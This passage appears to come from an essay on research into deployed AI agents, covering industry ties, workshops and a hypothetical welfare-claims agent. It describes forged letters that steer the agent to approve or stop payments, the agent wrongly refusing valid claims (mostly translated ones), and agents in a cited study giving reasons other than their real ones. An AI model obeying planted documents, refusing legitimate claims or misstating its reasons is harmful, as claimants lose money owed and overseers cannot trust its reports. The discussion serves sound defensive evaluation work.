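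Researchers also need companies' cooperation. Taraz and colleagues could not read the raw reasoning of the two closed models in their main experiments, because the developers do not reveal it. Gray Swan designed its contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, which gave the organisers expertise and the developers a say in what to test. The companies' involvement does not mean that they weakened the contest, and some of their models did badly in it.

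Money and careers create similar ties. Abdelnabi's CV lists grants of Google Cloud credits in 2021 and 2023, and at Microsoft she assessed flaws that outsiders had reported. That experience helps a researcher recognise which attacks matter in real products, but such ties can also make a group reluctant to criticise a former employer or a likely funder. Her present post is an endowed fellowship, which should reduce the pressure. Groups can help readers judge the influence of these ties by stating who paid, who provided access and whether a company could delay publication. Nichols and colleagues ask which security tasks are essential but unlikely to make money. Public or charitable funding would probably do the most good on those tasks.

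The field now has its own workshops. In *Agents in the Wild*, Song, Wang and colleagues describe their workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as the first dedicated to the safety, security and trustworthiness of deployed agents. It received 235 submissions, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*. NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* lists policy researchers alongside specialists in AI, security and computer systems. That is an improvement, though people such as welfare advisers are still unlikely to attend a machine-learning conference.

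### An agent that handles benefit claims

Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to read benefit claims and supporting letters, check income records, and decide whether to pay. A research group wants to know whether the office should keep using the agent.

The security researchers first try a forged letter saying that the regional office has already approved a claim. As with the travel refund, the remedy is for ordinary software to check the office's own records for the approval. They then try a letter in which a claimant's former partner falsely says that the claimant has found a job. If the agent stops her payments, the office loses nothing and may even appear to save money, so a threat model that covered only the office's budget would miss this attack.

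The safety researchers look for mistakes the agent makes on honest claims. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month, 9,000 of them valid, and the agent refuses 2% of the valid ones.

| Valid claims | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With translated letters | 900 | 99 | 11% |
| All others | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |
| Total | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |

The average doesn't show that more than half of the people wrongly refused had sent translated letters. If the office responds to forgeries by rejecting letters with unusual wording, it will reject more translations too. The security and safety researchers therefore have to test each change on both forged and genuine letters.

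The researchers who study social effects ask who can appeal. If one in five of the 180 people appeals and all of them win, 144 still go without money they are owed, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the agent's errors. Caseworkers could measure the errors better by deciding a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the agent's answer. If the agent also correctly refused the 1,000 invalid claims, a sample of 200 refusals should contain about 30 mistakes, only about six of which would have led to an appeal.

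Claimants also need to know why the agent refused them. The agents in *Trilemma* often gave reasons other than their real ones, so the office should not rely on an explanation the model writes afterwards. The model could instead extract the income figure from a letter, and ordinary software could compare it with the legal limit. The refusal notice would then give the figure, the letter it came from and the rule, so a claimant could point out, for example, that the model had read a yearly income as a monthly one. She would also need a caseworker with the power to reverse the decision, and perhaps payments while she waits.

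If the forged letters work, the group should tell the office as well as the model's developer. The developer may need months to retrain the model, but that same day the office can have caseworkers handle every claim that depends on a letter. The researchers can then publish the general weakness but withhold the letters' exact wording while other offices use the same agent. The office also has to find the people whose payments stopped because of a false letter, since some will not know they had anything to appeal.
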